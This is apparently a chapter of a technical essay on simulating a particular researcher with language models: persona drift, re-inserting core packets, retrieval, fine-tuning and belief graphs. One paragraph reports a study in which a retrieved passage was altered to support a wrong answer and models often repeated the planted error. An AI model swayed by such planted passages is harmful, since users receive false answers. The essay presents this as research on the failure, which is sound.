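One result does favour using the papers. Including the person's own papers raised the judge's score for avoiding approaches that the person had criticised. This was the only one of five such scores to rise in all four models. The gains were small, from 0.02 to 0.21 points, but they suggest that a record of what someone rejects is useful to the model.

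Some simulations use far less. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a tool for rehearsing a conversation with a possible collaborator. The tool gives GPT-5.1 only the researcher's name, fields and abstracts, and instructs it to stay within the publications and acknowledge topics outside them. That is sensible for a first meeting, but people mostly want a simulated researcher to judge plans the real one has never written about.

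### What published work leaves out

Gu and colleagues note that discussion with peers, revision and the conventions of a field shape papers, so they don't show a researcher's raw thinking. That process usually removes abandoned attempts, reasons for not pursuing a question and half-formed doubts, yet a large part of a researcher's judgment is deciding what not to do.

Suppose a researcher considers 40 ideas over ten years, drops 32 and publishes on the other 8. Their papers contain eight acceptances and hardly any rejections. Given 40 new ideas of similar quality, a simulation that endorses everything resembling the published work could accept them all and agree with the researcher on only eight. A simulation meant to pass on only the ideas that deserve the researcher's attention depends most on the rejections.

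Private material fills part of this gap. Referee reports, replies declining collaborations, comments on other people's drafts and lists of dropped projects record what the original rejected, often with the reason. Unlike papers, notes also include ideas the original soon gave up, so builders should label notes as tentative. Notes and drafts may plausibly help, but none of the studies above compares them with finished papers as material for simulating a researcher.

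An interview can recover what nobody wrote down. Park and colleagues used fixed questions with follow-ups that responded to the answers. This format would work well for asking the original what they tried in each abandoned project, what made them stop, and what would make them return to it. Park and colleagues' results with a fifth of the transcript suggest that even a half-hour interview could be useful, although attitudes to religion and family may be easier to pick up from a short conversation than taste in research.

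### The core packet and the searchable passages

Suppose the corpus has 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 900,000 words, after the held-out documents are removed. A context window of 131,000 tokens could hold about a ninth of that, with no room left for work. The builders therefore write a core packet of 3,000 tokens and split the corpus into 3,000 passages of 400 tokens for the model to search. The packet is a quarter of one per cent the size of the corpus, so it should contain only what bears on nearly every question.

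The results above suggest spending little of it on description. One possible split, which nobody has tested, is 300 tokens for who the person is and what they work on; 1,500 for ten past verdicts in their own words, each with the question that prompted it; 700 for their current positions and how confident they are in each; and 500 for ideas they dropped and opinions they changed, with reasons. The person being simulated can read all of it in about ten minutes and should correct it, particularly if a model wrote the first draft.

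A passage of 400 tokens is about 300 words, short enough to mislead. Many essays set out an opposing view before answering it, and if the two are split, a search may return the opposing view as though the original held it. Cutting at section breaks and overlapping neighbouring passages both help. With an overlap of 50 tokens, each passage adds only 350 new ones, so the total number of passages rises to about 3,430. Each passage should also carry its date, its authorship and whether it comes from a paper, a draft or a private note, because without these labels in the context window the model can't distinguish a considered position from a passing thought.

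## Re-inserting the person's material during a run

Re-insertion is the easiest anchor to build because it only involves putting the core packet of the person's material back among the latest text. This requires no access to the model's weights and no more of the person's time. It can reverse drift, but it adds no information that would make the simulation more faithful than it was at the start.

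### What to insert, when and where

Inserting the whole packet leaves the model the least to work out. A short reminder only refers the model back to the packet at the top of the context. Leins and colleagues used two sentences telling the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflects it. A writing sample, such as an old referee report, shows how the person reasoned about one case but doesn't describe the person. A targeted correction takes more effort, because someone or a second model has to review the simulation's recent work and write the correction during the run. For a simulated researcher it might read: "You have approved the last four plans without asking what result would make their authors give up. Ask that of the next one."

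Builders can insert the text at a fixed interval, such as every ten steps, or only when a test detects drift. Only the second method requires measurement, using a test that the simulation can fail and a score threshold for re-inserting the text.

The text can go in the system prompt, at the top of the context, or in a message just before the next step. The message seems to work better. Ding and colleagues tested the same reminder in each place with four Anthropic models during a long coding session. The system prompt version scored 0.15 to 0.43 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. They suggest that a recent exchange influences the model more than a distant instruction does, which agrees with the evidence that replies follow the latest message.

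Builders also have to decide whether to keep the inserted text in the context or remove it after one reply. This choice has the largest effect on cost.

### What it costs

Re-inserting the 3,000-token packet after every tenth step of a 100-step run takes nine copies, since one after step 100 would be useless. If each step also adds 1,000 tokens of notes, search results and drafts, the model processes 102,000 tokens at step 100, counting the original packet but not the re-inserted copies. Over the whole run it processes about 5.25 million tokens, again without the copies, because it goes through the entire context at every step.

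If a 3,000-token packet is inserted every 10 steps of a 100-step run and each copy is left in place, the model reads the first copy at 90 later steps, the second at 80, and so on down to 10, for a total of 450 extra readings.

| Treatment of the inserted packet | Extra context at step 100 (tokens) | Extra tokens processed over the run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it after one reply | 0 | 27,000 | 0.5% |
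| Keep only the latest copy | 3,000 | 270,000 | 5% |
| Keep every copy | 27,000 | 1,350,000 | 26% |

Keeping every copy brings the context to 129,000 tokens, almost the limit of a 131,000-token window. A slightly longer run would trigger compaction, which would discard details of the research to make room for nine copies of the same text. Removing the packet after one reply adds very few tokens, but the model has a copy in view on only nine of the 100 steps. Keeping only the latest copy seems like a sensible compromise, though none of the studies below tested it.

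Real bills are lower than these totals suggest, because many providers charge less for the opening part of a context if it has not changed since the last step. This is another reason to insert the person's material at the end, since a change at the top removes the discount on everything after it.

Detecting drift can take far more tokens than correcting it. If builders fork the run to ask held-out questions, each copy must process the whole context, which is 53,000 tokens after step 50. Noticing a fall of 0.12 takes 112 questions, so one test uses about 5.9 million tokens, more than the entire run. Discounts for repeated text would greatly reduce the price. A judge model that reads only the latest few pages would be cheaper still, but it can rate manner much more easily than judgment.

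### Re-insertion in simulated students

Leins and colleagues compared these options in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using the simulated students with ADHD described earlier. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) each played the student 25 times for every combination of two symptom intensities and six conditions. The student wrote half of the turns and a friend, played by DeepSeek, wrote the rest. After every four turns, all four models read only those turns and rated the student on 18 symptoms.

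In the two conditions with a fixed schedule, the researchers inserted text after turns 8, 16 and 24. In the three conditions with detection, they compared each new rating with the one from turn 4 and inserted text if the difference reached about 4.3 points on the 54-point scale. Only the model playing the student saw the inserted text, and only for its next reply.

The re-inserted text was either the full persona description, the two-sentence reminder, or a targeted correction. For the correction, a separate copy of DeepSeek received the persona, the last four messages, and a table of how each symptom's rating had changed since turn 4. It wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to express more or less strongly.

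| Inserted text | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Cut in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | On detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | On detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted correction | On detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

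Every kind of insertion slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages make the results look better than they were because they cover only the decline after turn 8, when the first insertion could take effect. Students who received the full persona still lost half of their starting score.

Even with the targeted correction, the students lost nearly 8 points. The fitted rate for the later turns accounts for less than 2 of those points, so the students had lost about 6 before the first correction. It is unknown whether an earlier correction would have prevented this, but a first correction at turn 8 was clearly late for this task. Builders of a simulated researcher should measure how fast their own simulation drifts in its first few steps before choosing a correction interval.

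Detecting drift brought no overall gain over the fixed schedule. It also led to more insertions, with the typical conversation receiving four or five full personas or reminders, compared with three on the schedule. Leins and colleagues note that a detector can act only once drift is large enough to notice, while a schedule can act earlier. A different threshold might do better, but given the costs worked out above, a builder would want good evidence of a benefit before using detection only to time insertions.

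The full persona did somewhat better than the short reminder across all conversations, but the difference was not statistically reliable at either symptom level alone. Reminders reliably beat doing nothing only for students with strong symptoms. One explanation the researchers offer is that a reminder is enough to restore an obvious persona but too vague to restore a subtle one. If so, reminders are a poor choice for a simulated researcher, who may differ only slightly from a competent generic researcher.

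The targeted correction worked, which suggests that telling the model what has gone wrong helps. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the correction also involved a second model that was given the latest messages and item-by-item ratings. The correction also drew on the same 18 items that produced the final score.

### A short anchor in long coding sessions

Ding and colleagues tested a much shorter insertion in far longer sessions. They inserted an anchor of about 78 tokens once. In the first message, they reminded the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no continuity between sessions. In the second, they asked for a one-line command and showed an example of the right answer. A scripted reply follows each message, and the whole exchange stays in the context.

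One study gave 23 models from ten organisations the same long coding session and asked them five questions, such as which programming language they like best. A judge model scored how well each answer kept the assistant's usual reserve, from 0 to 3. Compared with meaningless text of the same length, the session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. With the anchor, nearly all of them scored close to 3. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the anchor still had its full effect after 20 further exchanges.

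In some of these results, the anchor did not restore an earlier manner. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after the meaningless text and 0.93 after the real session, so it had not drifted, yet it scored 2.77 with the anchor. The anchor gave the model the manner that the inserted text described, whatever its manner had been before. A core packet could likewise make a simulated person more like the packet than it was at step 0, which would produce a caricature if the packet is a simplified portrait.

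To see how much of the effect came from the anchor's content, the researchers used a placebo anchor, an inserted text of the same form but without the relevant content. Their placebos kept the same four short messages and asked for unit conversions, section headings or numbered lists. The test covered ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5:

| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
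| Placebo: section headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's gain, so any brisk, orderly exchange partly reset the model's manner. The rest of the gain depended on the anchor's content. Stating the instructions at the start of the context and again just before the question worked at least as well as the anchor but used about twice as many tokens.

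The placebo did even better on output formats. Ding and colleagues asked for data in four strict formats that the anchor never mentions, and checked the answers with a program rather than a judge. The model complied 82.1 per cent of the time with no insertion, 90.2 per cent with the anchor and 89.4 per cent with the unit-conversion placebo, so reminding the model who it was added nothing measurable beyond the placebo's effect. The anchor's benefit also shrank from 12.9 percentage points immediately after insertion to 3.3 points a hundred messages later.

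Anyone testing a re-inserted packet should therefore include a placebo. For the 3,000-token packet, this could be a text with the same length, headings, and mixture of verdicts and positions, but on an unrelated subject such as restaurant reviews. If the placebo raises A(t) as much as the real packet does, the improvement came from the interruption and not from the person's writings.

The size of these effects is uncertain because it may depend on which model does the scoring. Across all 57 coding sessions, estimates of average drift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 points depending on the family of judge models. The anchor and placebo scores come from only one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The anchor's gain of about 1.4 points is much larger than the spread between judge families, so it is probably real, but other judges might find a much larger or smaller gain.

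Compaction did not reset the drift in these sessions, and it can also distort the simulated person's opinions. If the core packet sits among the ordinary messages, the summarising model may shorten it and drop the qualifications from those opinions. Builders should keep the packet outside the part of the context that the system summarises and insert it again after each compaction.

Neither study simulates a real individual. The students' scores measure only how far they moved from their own early behaviour, and the coding study concerns the default assistant, so both studies are evidence about C but not A.

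The difference in subject may also explain why one anchor lasted and the other faded. Developers train models extensively to act as the assistant, so a short push in that direction may be enough. An anchor for a student with ADHD or a particular researcher has to work against that training. The experiments also differed in whether they kept or removed the inserted text, so nobody can yet say which factor matters more. It is safer to plan for the anchor to fade, as it did with the students.

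### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that drift reaches a stable level and that reminders lower it. They had small open-weight models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had the customer's original goal in its context. Call the difference D<sub>t</sub>. Their model of how it changes is

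D<sub>t+1</sub> = D<sub>t</sub> + g(D<sub>t</sub>) + η<sub>t</sub> − δ<sub>t</sub>

where g is a systematic pull, η<sub>t</sub> is random noise and δ<sub>t</sub> is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls D down when it is high and up when it is low, D settles around some level D*. To estimate that level, they fitted a straight line to the changes, D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + bD<sub>t</sub>, which gives D* = −a/b.

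Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average difference by 6 to 12 per cent in the three models. A judge model's rating of how well the customer kept to its profile and goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. These gains are modest, but restating the goal takes very little effort.

The evidence for a stable level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues write that reminders consistently lower this level, but while the estimate falls from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, it rises from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B. The fitted lines also have a problem. Rearranging the equation gives D<sub>t+1</sub> = a + (1 + b)D<sub>t</sub>, so each turn multiplies any distance from D* by 1 + b. For the 70B model, b is about −1, so one turn's distance gives almost no information about the next. That describes noise around a constant level, with no sign of a gradual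 approach to it. For the 8B model with reminders, b is −2.44, so each deviation would reverse direction and grow by 44 per cent every turn instead of settling.

The conversations were short, so these estimates are rough, but they do support the more limited finding that the difference didn't grow steadily over those turns. If most of the difference was there from the beginning, reminders are the wrong way to reduce it.

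### Forcing attention onto the prompt

Split-softmax, an older method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, strengthens the original prompt without inserting anything, by changing how the model distributes attention while it writes. As before, let π be the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. The method raises this share to π<sup>k</sup>, where k is a number between 0 and 1 and a value of 1 changes nothing. It reduces the weights on all other text in proportion, so that the total is still one. If the prompt's share has fallen to 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is 0.20.

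They compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the other speaker's messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Over 16 turns, guidance worked very well in the first round and then lost its effect. Split-softmax held the persona better than repetition early in the conversation. Repetition did better later but used up a large part of the context window.

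All three methods reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test, and the stronger the intervention, the larger the loss. If that carries over, a builder who repeats the packet at every step may get a simulated researcher that is more in character but worse at research. The comparison is small and old, with one LLaMA2 model and five personas, and newer models may lose less from repetition. Split-softmax also requires control over the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to their models do not normally allow.

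### How repetition goes wrong

The best-documented failure is that a correction fades before the next one is made. In the student experiment's fixed schedule, the symptom score rose by an average of 0.8 points in the four turns after each insertion of the full persona, and fell by an average of 5.2 points over the other four-turn stretches. The 5.2-point average includes the steep decline before the first insertion, so it exaggerates the contrast.

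Leins and colleagues then tried five insertions instead of three in separate conversations. After turn 24, the students given five insertions were 4.6 points ahead, but only they had just received the persona. By turn 28 both groups had recently received it and scored almost the same, 13.6 and 13.2, so the two extra insertions had hardly any lasting benefit. The delivery method probably contributed, since the student wrote two replies in each stretch and could see the persona for only one of them.

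If inserting the packet helps mainly with the next reply, it makes sense to insert it before the replies that matter most. A simulated researcher needs the packet more when deciding whether a paper's approach is worth pursuing than when downloading the paper. Inserting it before each such decision, instead of at every tenth step, would use roughly the same number of tokens. This schedule is a guess based on the student results and would need its own test.

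Re-inserting the packet can also make the simulation copy the person's phrases too often. Models readily imitate recent text, and a packet inserted nine times shows the model the same ten verdicts nine times. The simulation may start to describe every plan with the person's favourite complaint, including plans that don't deserve it. Nobody seems to have measured this for re-inserted packets, but a related failure appeared in the Personal Imitation Game, where repeating a friend's greeting three times helped to reveal the machine. Copying also misleads the builders, because a simulation that constantly quotes the person looks more faithful to a casual reader.

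Rotating the material reduces the repetition. If each insertion contains three of the ten verdicts, each verdict appears an average of 2.7 times over nine insertions instead of nine times. Builders can also count how often runs of five or more words from the packet appear in the simulation's work, and compare that with how often the person repeats such phrases in new writing.

The most serious risk for a simulated researcher is that re-insertion leads it to apply old views to new problems. Suppose the packet records the original's verdict that a method is hopeless because it needs far more computing power than anyone has. At step 40 the simulation reads a paper that cuts the requirement by a factor of a hundred. The original would reconsider, and the simulation may too, but it may go back to the old verdict at step 50, when the packet returns word for word as the latest text in the context.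 Compaction makes this worse, because by then the paper may have shrunk to one line of a summary while the packet comes back at full length.

The models Gu and colleagues tested already tended to reuse a researcher's old methods on new topics, and re-insertion would repeatedly give a model material containing such methods.

Each verdict in the packet should give its date, its reason and, if the original can supply it, what would change their mind, for example "hopeless at 2023 prices; I would look again if it became ten times cheaper". The builders can also place the run's main findings after the packet each time they insert it, so that the new evidence is the more recent text.

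Ordinary held-out questions will not reveal this failure, because their answers date from before the run and a simulation that sticks to the person's old conclusions scores well on them. A(t) could rise after each insertion while the simulation's judgment on its current problems gets worse. To detect this, builders need questions whose answers depend on something the simulation read during the run, along with the answers the person gave after reading the same thing.

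## Retrieving passages from the person's writings

Re-inserting the core packet doesn't give the model the rest of the person's writings. Retrieval adds passages from those writings at each step that calls for judgment.

### One search, step by step

Before the run, a small separate model, called an embedding model, turns each of the 3,000 passages into a list of numbers. Its training gives texts about similar things similar lists. During the run it does the same to a query, a short text that expresses what the simulation needs to know. Write **x** for the query's list and **z**<sub>i</sub> for that of passage *i*, both scaled to length one. The similarity between them is

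s<sub>i</sub> = **x** · **z**<sub>i</sub>

and the program ranks the passages by it.

Suppose the simulated researcher has to decide, in 2026, whether it is worth spending six months testing a new safety method on one small model. An invented search might return these passages:

| Passage | Similarity | Score after weighting by date |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, 2016: small models are the right place to start | 0.76 | 0.38 |
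| Referee report, 2024: one model size shows nothing, so test three | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Draft of the same report, 2024 | 0.73 | Dropped as a duplicate |
| Email, 2025: declines a project that had only a small model | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Talk, 2021: how to choose problems | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Note, 2022: travel budget | 0.31 | Dropped as irrelevant |

The filters use two thresholds from *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which discarded passages whose similarity to the query was below 0.35, treated two passages as duplicates if their similarity to each other was above 0.92, and kept at most five passages. Without the duplicate filter, drafts and reposts of one document could take up all five places.

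The last column multiplies each similarity by 0.5<sup>age/10</sup>, which halves a passage's score for every ten years of age. This moves the 2016 essay from first place to third. The weighting is crude because it also lowers the scores of old opinions the researcher still holds. Builders can tune the ten-year figure on held-out questions, or mark abandoned opinions by hand and leave the others at full weight.

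Finally, the program places the surviving passages, with their dates and sources, just before the question, because replies follow the latest text most closely. It should remove them after the reply. Five passages of 400 tokens at each of 100 steps total 200,000 tokens, which would overflow a 131,000-token window long before the end of the run if they all stayed. If the program removes them after each reply, they add about 4 per cent to the 5.25 million tokens that the run processes.

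How many passages to retrieve and how to write the query are less settled. The simulation in the Personal Imitation Game used the whole chat so far as its query and received 50 chunks of 500 tokens, which made up about 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens in each prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues did not tune the size or number of chunks. A whole chat works as a query when it covers one topic, but a research step may contain an abstract, some notes and an unfinished objection, and one list of numbers representing all of that would not match any passage well. For such a step, a single sentence stating the decision to be made is a better query.

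### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Builders can also train the model itself on the person's writings. Guo and colleagues compared this with retrieval, using one volunteer's private messages from about ten years. After cleaning, the archive held 72,652 messages in 12,151 conversations, or about 1.16 million tokens, close to the size of the corpus in the running example.

All five simulations used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, because retraining all the weights made the model much worse. They also tried plain retrieval and A-Mem, a memory system that links stored notes to one another. The simulations used fine-tuning alone, retrieval alone, A-Mem alone, fine-tuning with retrieval, and fine-tuning with A-Mem.

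The test used 60 prompts, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. For each prompt, judges ranked the volunteer's real reply and the simulated ones by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years and were not close relatives. Five were strangers who had read a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

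The strangers preferred the memory-only simulation's replies to the real ones by a wide margin (p ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>). The acquaintances ranked the real replies first most often, and significantly preferred them to those of the best simulation, which combined memory and fine-tuning (p ≈ 0.006). Someone who doesn't know the person can only judge whether a reply suits the profile, and the same is true of a reviewer who has never worked with the researcher being simulated.

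Among acquaintances, fine-tuning with retrieval beat retrieval alone in 69 per cent of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61 per cent. Fine-tuning alone also beat retrieval alone in 61 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly captures style, which matters most in everyday chat, while retrieval and memory capture opinions.

The paper's examples support this only in part. Asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big cities. The fine-tuned model's answer called it a tough question and took no side, and the answer from retrieval alone found merit in both. Only fine-tuning and retrieval together produced a firm opinion, that small cities were too slow. Asked about films, the fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction, retrieval alone named action and fantasy, and the two together named mostly science fiction. These can't all be the volunteer's tastes,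 and the paper doesn't include the volunteer's own answer. The significance tests cover only the overall ranking, not the division between style and opinion.

The researchers then varied how many recent years of messages the combination of memory and fine-tuning could use. Results improved up to about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly. They measured this only by how many words the simulated replies shared with the real ones. Matching the person's style raises that score, and a longer period also means more text, so this is weak evidence for ignoring writings more than eight years old.

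This study used one volunteer, one small model and seven acquaintances, who all judged the same 60 prompts. Its "opinions" are replies about films or cities that friends find plausible, and producing those is very different from judging a research plan.

Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning mainly improves a simulation's manner. Wellyanto and colleagues cite IMPersona, in which judges who knew a person chatted with a simulation of them. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting in that study, but such chats mostly test manner. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought a model closer to the researchers' wording but not to their assumptions. Builders of a simulated researcher should therefore try retrieval first and add fine-tuning if manner also matters.

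Fine-tuning could help against drift because trained weights stay in place as the context grows. Retrieval lets builders see which passage influenced an answer, and they can add this week's email or delete a held-out document without retraining.

### Free text or a graph of beliefs

Some builders store information about the person as a knowledge graph, a network of short facts, instead of as searchable passages. Each fact links two items by a relation, such as *Alice – has ideology – conservatism*. The program looks up facts by relation, for instance everything Alice values.

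A graph is short, and the person can check it in minutes. When a belief changes, builders replace one fact. But someone, usually a model, has to reduce the writings to facts, which loses reasons and adds interpretation. The extraction instructions in *HGP* (2026) count the remark "I've been playing basketball a lot lately" as fairly strong evidence that the speaker likes basketball. By the same logic, a researcher's remark that they have been reading a lot about a method would count as evidence that they like it, when they may be preparing to attack it. *Synonymix* (2026) goes further and has a language model, writing as a psychologist, sociologist or anthropologist, add the values and motivations it finds in a life story, so the simulation may retrieve another model's interpretation of the person.

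A model given free text can also invent details about the person. In *AI and My Values* (2026), personas built from people's own conversations inferred concrete details that those people had never stated. But a passage in the person's own words at least lets the model or a later reader check an inference against it.

*ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of a graph as an anchor. The researchers simulated a mayoral election in a fictional town with five characters. Another model acted as game master and decided what happened. The researchers wrote graphs by hand for the two candidates. The graph for Alice, a conservative, had 17 items and 16 links, and the graph for Bob, a progressive, had 16 items and 15 links. The other characters were two voters and someone spreading disinformation about Alice.

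The simulation ran for seven steps, each representing an hour. At each step, a character received an observation, recalled related memories, and combined them into a summary of its situation. A model used this summary to decide which relation types and keywords to look up. The program added the matching facts to the summary as sentences, and then the character acted. The design also allows characters to update their own graphs, but the researchers did not build that part.

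They compared this with two alternatives. In the baseline, a model worked out the character's identity from its memories at every step. In the other, the whole graph was always in the context. They ran each version four times with each of three models.

To measure recall, the researchers gave the candidates a 20-question quiz about themselves at each step and scored the answers by similarity to the correct ones. The baseline's average score was between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the model, and tended to fall over time with the two GPT models. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval raised Alice's score at the seventh step from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60.

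Retrieval also shortened the time taken to get through all seven steps, which Platnick and colleagues call convergence time. It fell by 19 per cent with GPT-4o, from 127 minutes, and by 58 per cent with GPT-4o mini, from 524 minutes to 218. They attribute this mostly to fewer circular conversations. With the whole graph in the context instead, convergence time fell by 41 per cent with GPT-4o, but only to 409 minutes with GPT-4o mini.

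Better recall of identity facts is weak evidence of fidelity. The candidates could look things up in their graphs during the quiz, and the correct answers came from those same graphs, while the baseline had no graph to consult. Alice is also a made-up character, so there are no real decisions to compare with the simulation's. And knowing a fact about someone rarely settles how they would judge a particular case. For example, "Alice values tradition" does not determine how she would vote on a loan to restore the old town hall.

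In a second measure, GPT-4.1 rated how well each action fitted the character. This was closer to a judgment of fidelity, but its scores could easily be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B scored around 9 out of 10 under every condition, but its characters were mostly stuck in repetitive conversations and so did little that could contradict their descriptions.

A graph of 16 facts would also fit easily into the core packet, so the experiment provides little evidence about searching a large corpus. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Root Memory*, compared search methods on about 15,000 stored facts about 20 users and found no consistent advantage for graphs. On four-option multiple-choice questions, three graph methods scored 25, 39 and 42 per cent, three embedding models scored between 34 and 41, and a simple keyword search scored 40.

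### When the corpus has no answer

The corpus contains an answer to the question about testing on one small model. The referee report contains a verdict, and the email shows the researcher acting on it. Both are recent, so a simulation that reads them has good reason to ask for tests on three sizes of model.

Suppose the simulation is next asked whether to pay people to label 50,000 model answers as honest or deceptive. The closest passage, with a similarity of 0.72, comes from a 2023 referee report on software that recognises road signs. In it, the person advised the researchers to stop adjusting their model and spend the money on more labels. The simulation approves the plan and quotes the report.

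The researcher's advice relied on the fact that almost anyone can label road signs correctly. But it is unclear whether people can recognise a deceptive answer, and the researcher has never written about that. The simulation's answer looks very faithful because it includes a real quotation and a date, but the researcher's view is unknown.

Searching by similarity makes this mistake likely, because similarity reflects a passage's topic and wording rather than whether its reasoning applies. Ding, Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,216 questions to isolate the problem. Each question has one stored memory that resembles it and another that is needed to answer it correctly. In one example, a user who likes fish tanks asks for advice, and the right answer depends on a memory about their cat. A standard embedding search that returned 30 memories found the similar memory 83 per cent of the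 time and the needed one 27 per cent of the time.

| Memories the search returned | Questions | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deciding memory | 126 | 75.4 |
| Both | 470 | 60.9 |
| Neither | 258 | 24.4 |
| Only the similar memory | 1,362 | 22.7 |

Retrieving only the similar memory was no better than random guessing, which would score 25 per cent. Even when the deciding memory was present, adding the similar one made results worse. The researchers chose questions where the most similar memory is not the one that logically decides the answer, so these figures overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

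As a partial remedy, they had a model write rules from the stored memories in advance, each with its evidence and the conditions under which it applies. Another model then checked which rules were relevant to each question. This raised accuracy to 55 per cent, from 43 per cent for the best ordinary search. For a researcher, such a rule might be, "When a plan depends on human labels, ask whether the labellers can tell the right answer." Builders who keep the original passage attached to each rule get a graph's structure without losing the person's words.

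Builders can also let the simulation say that the corpus doesn't settle a question, but instructing it to do so is not enough. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models that were told to abstain when the supplied passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3 per cent of the time. When one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent of those answers repeated the planted error. Having the models reason first made little difference. Comparing each answer with the one the model gave without any passages cut the rate to 13.3 per cent, but it also rejected many correct answers.

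Setiawan's false passages and the genuine but unrelated road-sign report pose a similar problem, since both look as if they answer the question. Newer, larger models might be more careful, but *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that every model it tested often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the supplied text could not answer the question.

The similarity scores can give some warning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evoking User Memory*, use the average similarity of the top results to decide whether one search is enough. If the average is high, they accept the results, and if it is low, they search again using a blend of the query and the passages already found. In between, they look at how evenly the scores are spread, measured by entropy:

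p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>λs<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>λs<sub>j</sub></sup>,  H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

Here λ controls how strongly differences between the scores count. A low H means that one or two passages stand out, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence.

In the first example, the four surviving passages have similarities of 0.76, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.52, an average of 0.66. Suppose the top four for the labelling question are 0.72, 0.44, 0.41 and 0.39, an average of 0.49. The lower average correctly suggests that the corpus has little on the subject. With λ = 10, however, the entropy H is 1.09 for the first question and 0.51 for the second, so the entropy rule would assign more confidence to the second, misleading result. Builders should therefore use the average, not the entropy, to detect a lack of evidence.

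Before using a retrieved verdict, it also helps to have the simulation write down the reason behind it and check that the reason holds in the new case. If it doesn't, the question can go on a list to ask the person.

### Queries from a drifted run

When a simulation has drifted from the person, its search queries reflect the drift. Suppose that by step 60 the simulated researcher has turned into a generic careful assistant and is inclined to approve a plan for staged testing. It might search for "benefits of staged testing before release". The search returns the few sentences in which the real researcher conceded some benefits, and misses the essay arguing that such tests measure the wrong thing. The simulation then has quotations to support an opinion that the real researcher rejects.

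Models are poor at rejecting a query's assumptions. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STALE* with questions that took an outdated fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan for a daily cyclist who had since broken a leg. The models often accepted the assumption. The best model scored 55.2 per cent across all three kinds of question in the benchmark.

The query should therefore come from the material under review, not from the simulation's opinion of it. Builders can use the plan's own summary as the query, or fork a fresh copy, give it only the core packet and the plan, and have it write the query. A second, fixed query for objections would find opposing passages even when the simulation isn't looking for them. Builders can also compare the passages found by the run's query with those found by the fresh copy's query. If only one of the five passages matches,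 the run's query has drifted.

### Opinions the person has abandoned

When a search returns an old opinion alongside the current one, the model may choose the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8 per cent. Every error repeated the outdated version.

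Retrieving more text did not help. On a related test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 per cent when the search returned 512 tokens instead of 64, although the latest statement was present every time.

Age may not be the only cause, because the outdated facts often matched common knowledge, such as who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the replacements were made up. A simulated researcher could have the same problem, because a famous early essay is probably in the model's pre-training text and a recent private email is not.

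Poikarayil and colleagues suggest that memory systems should remove, down-weight or explicitly mark replaced facts. If the builders of a simulated researcher have kept the old opinion, the current one and the reason for the change, they can link the three so that a search that finds the old passage returns them all, with the current opinion last. But someone has to notice the change to make these links, and researchers often publish something incompatible with an old position without saying so.

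### Quotation in place of reasoning

A simulation can retrieve and quote the right passage and still reach the conclusion it would have reached without that passage. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's personality scores from their writing and found that the predictions often stayed close to the population average. The low average error hid this problem, because most people score near the average.

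Builders can test whether the retrieved passages affect the model's verdict by forking the run. One copy gets passages from the person's corpus, and the other gets passages by a researcher who holds the opposite view. If both copies reach the same verdict and only the quotations differ, the passages aren't affecting the verdict. If the verdicts differ, the model is using what it reads, although that doesn't show that it reasons the way the person does.

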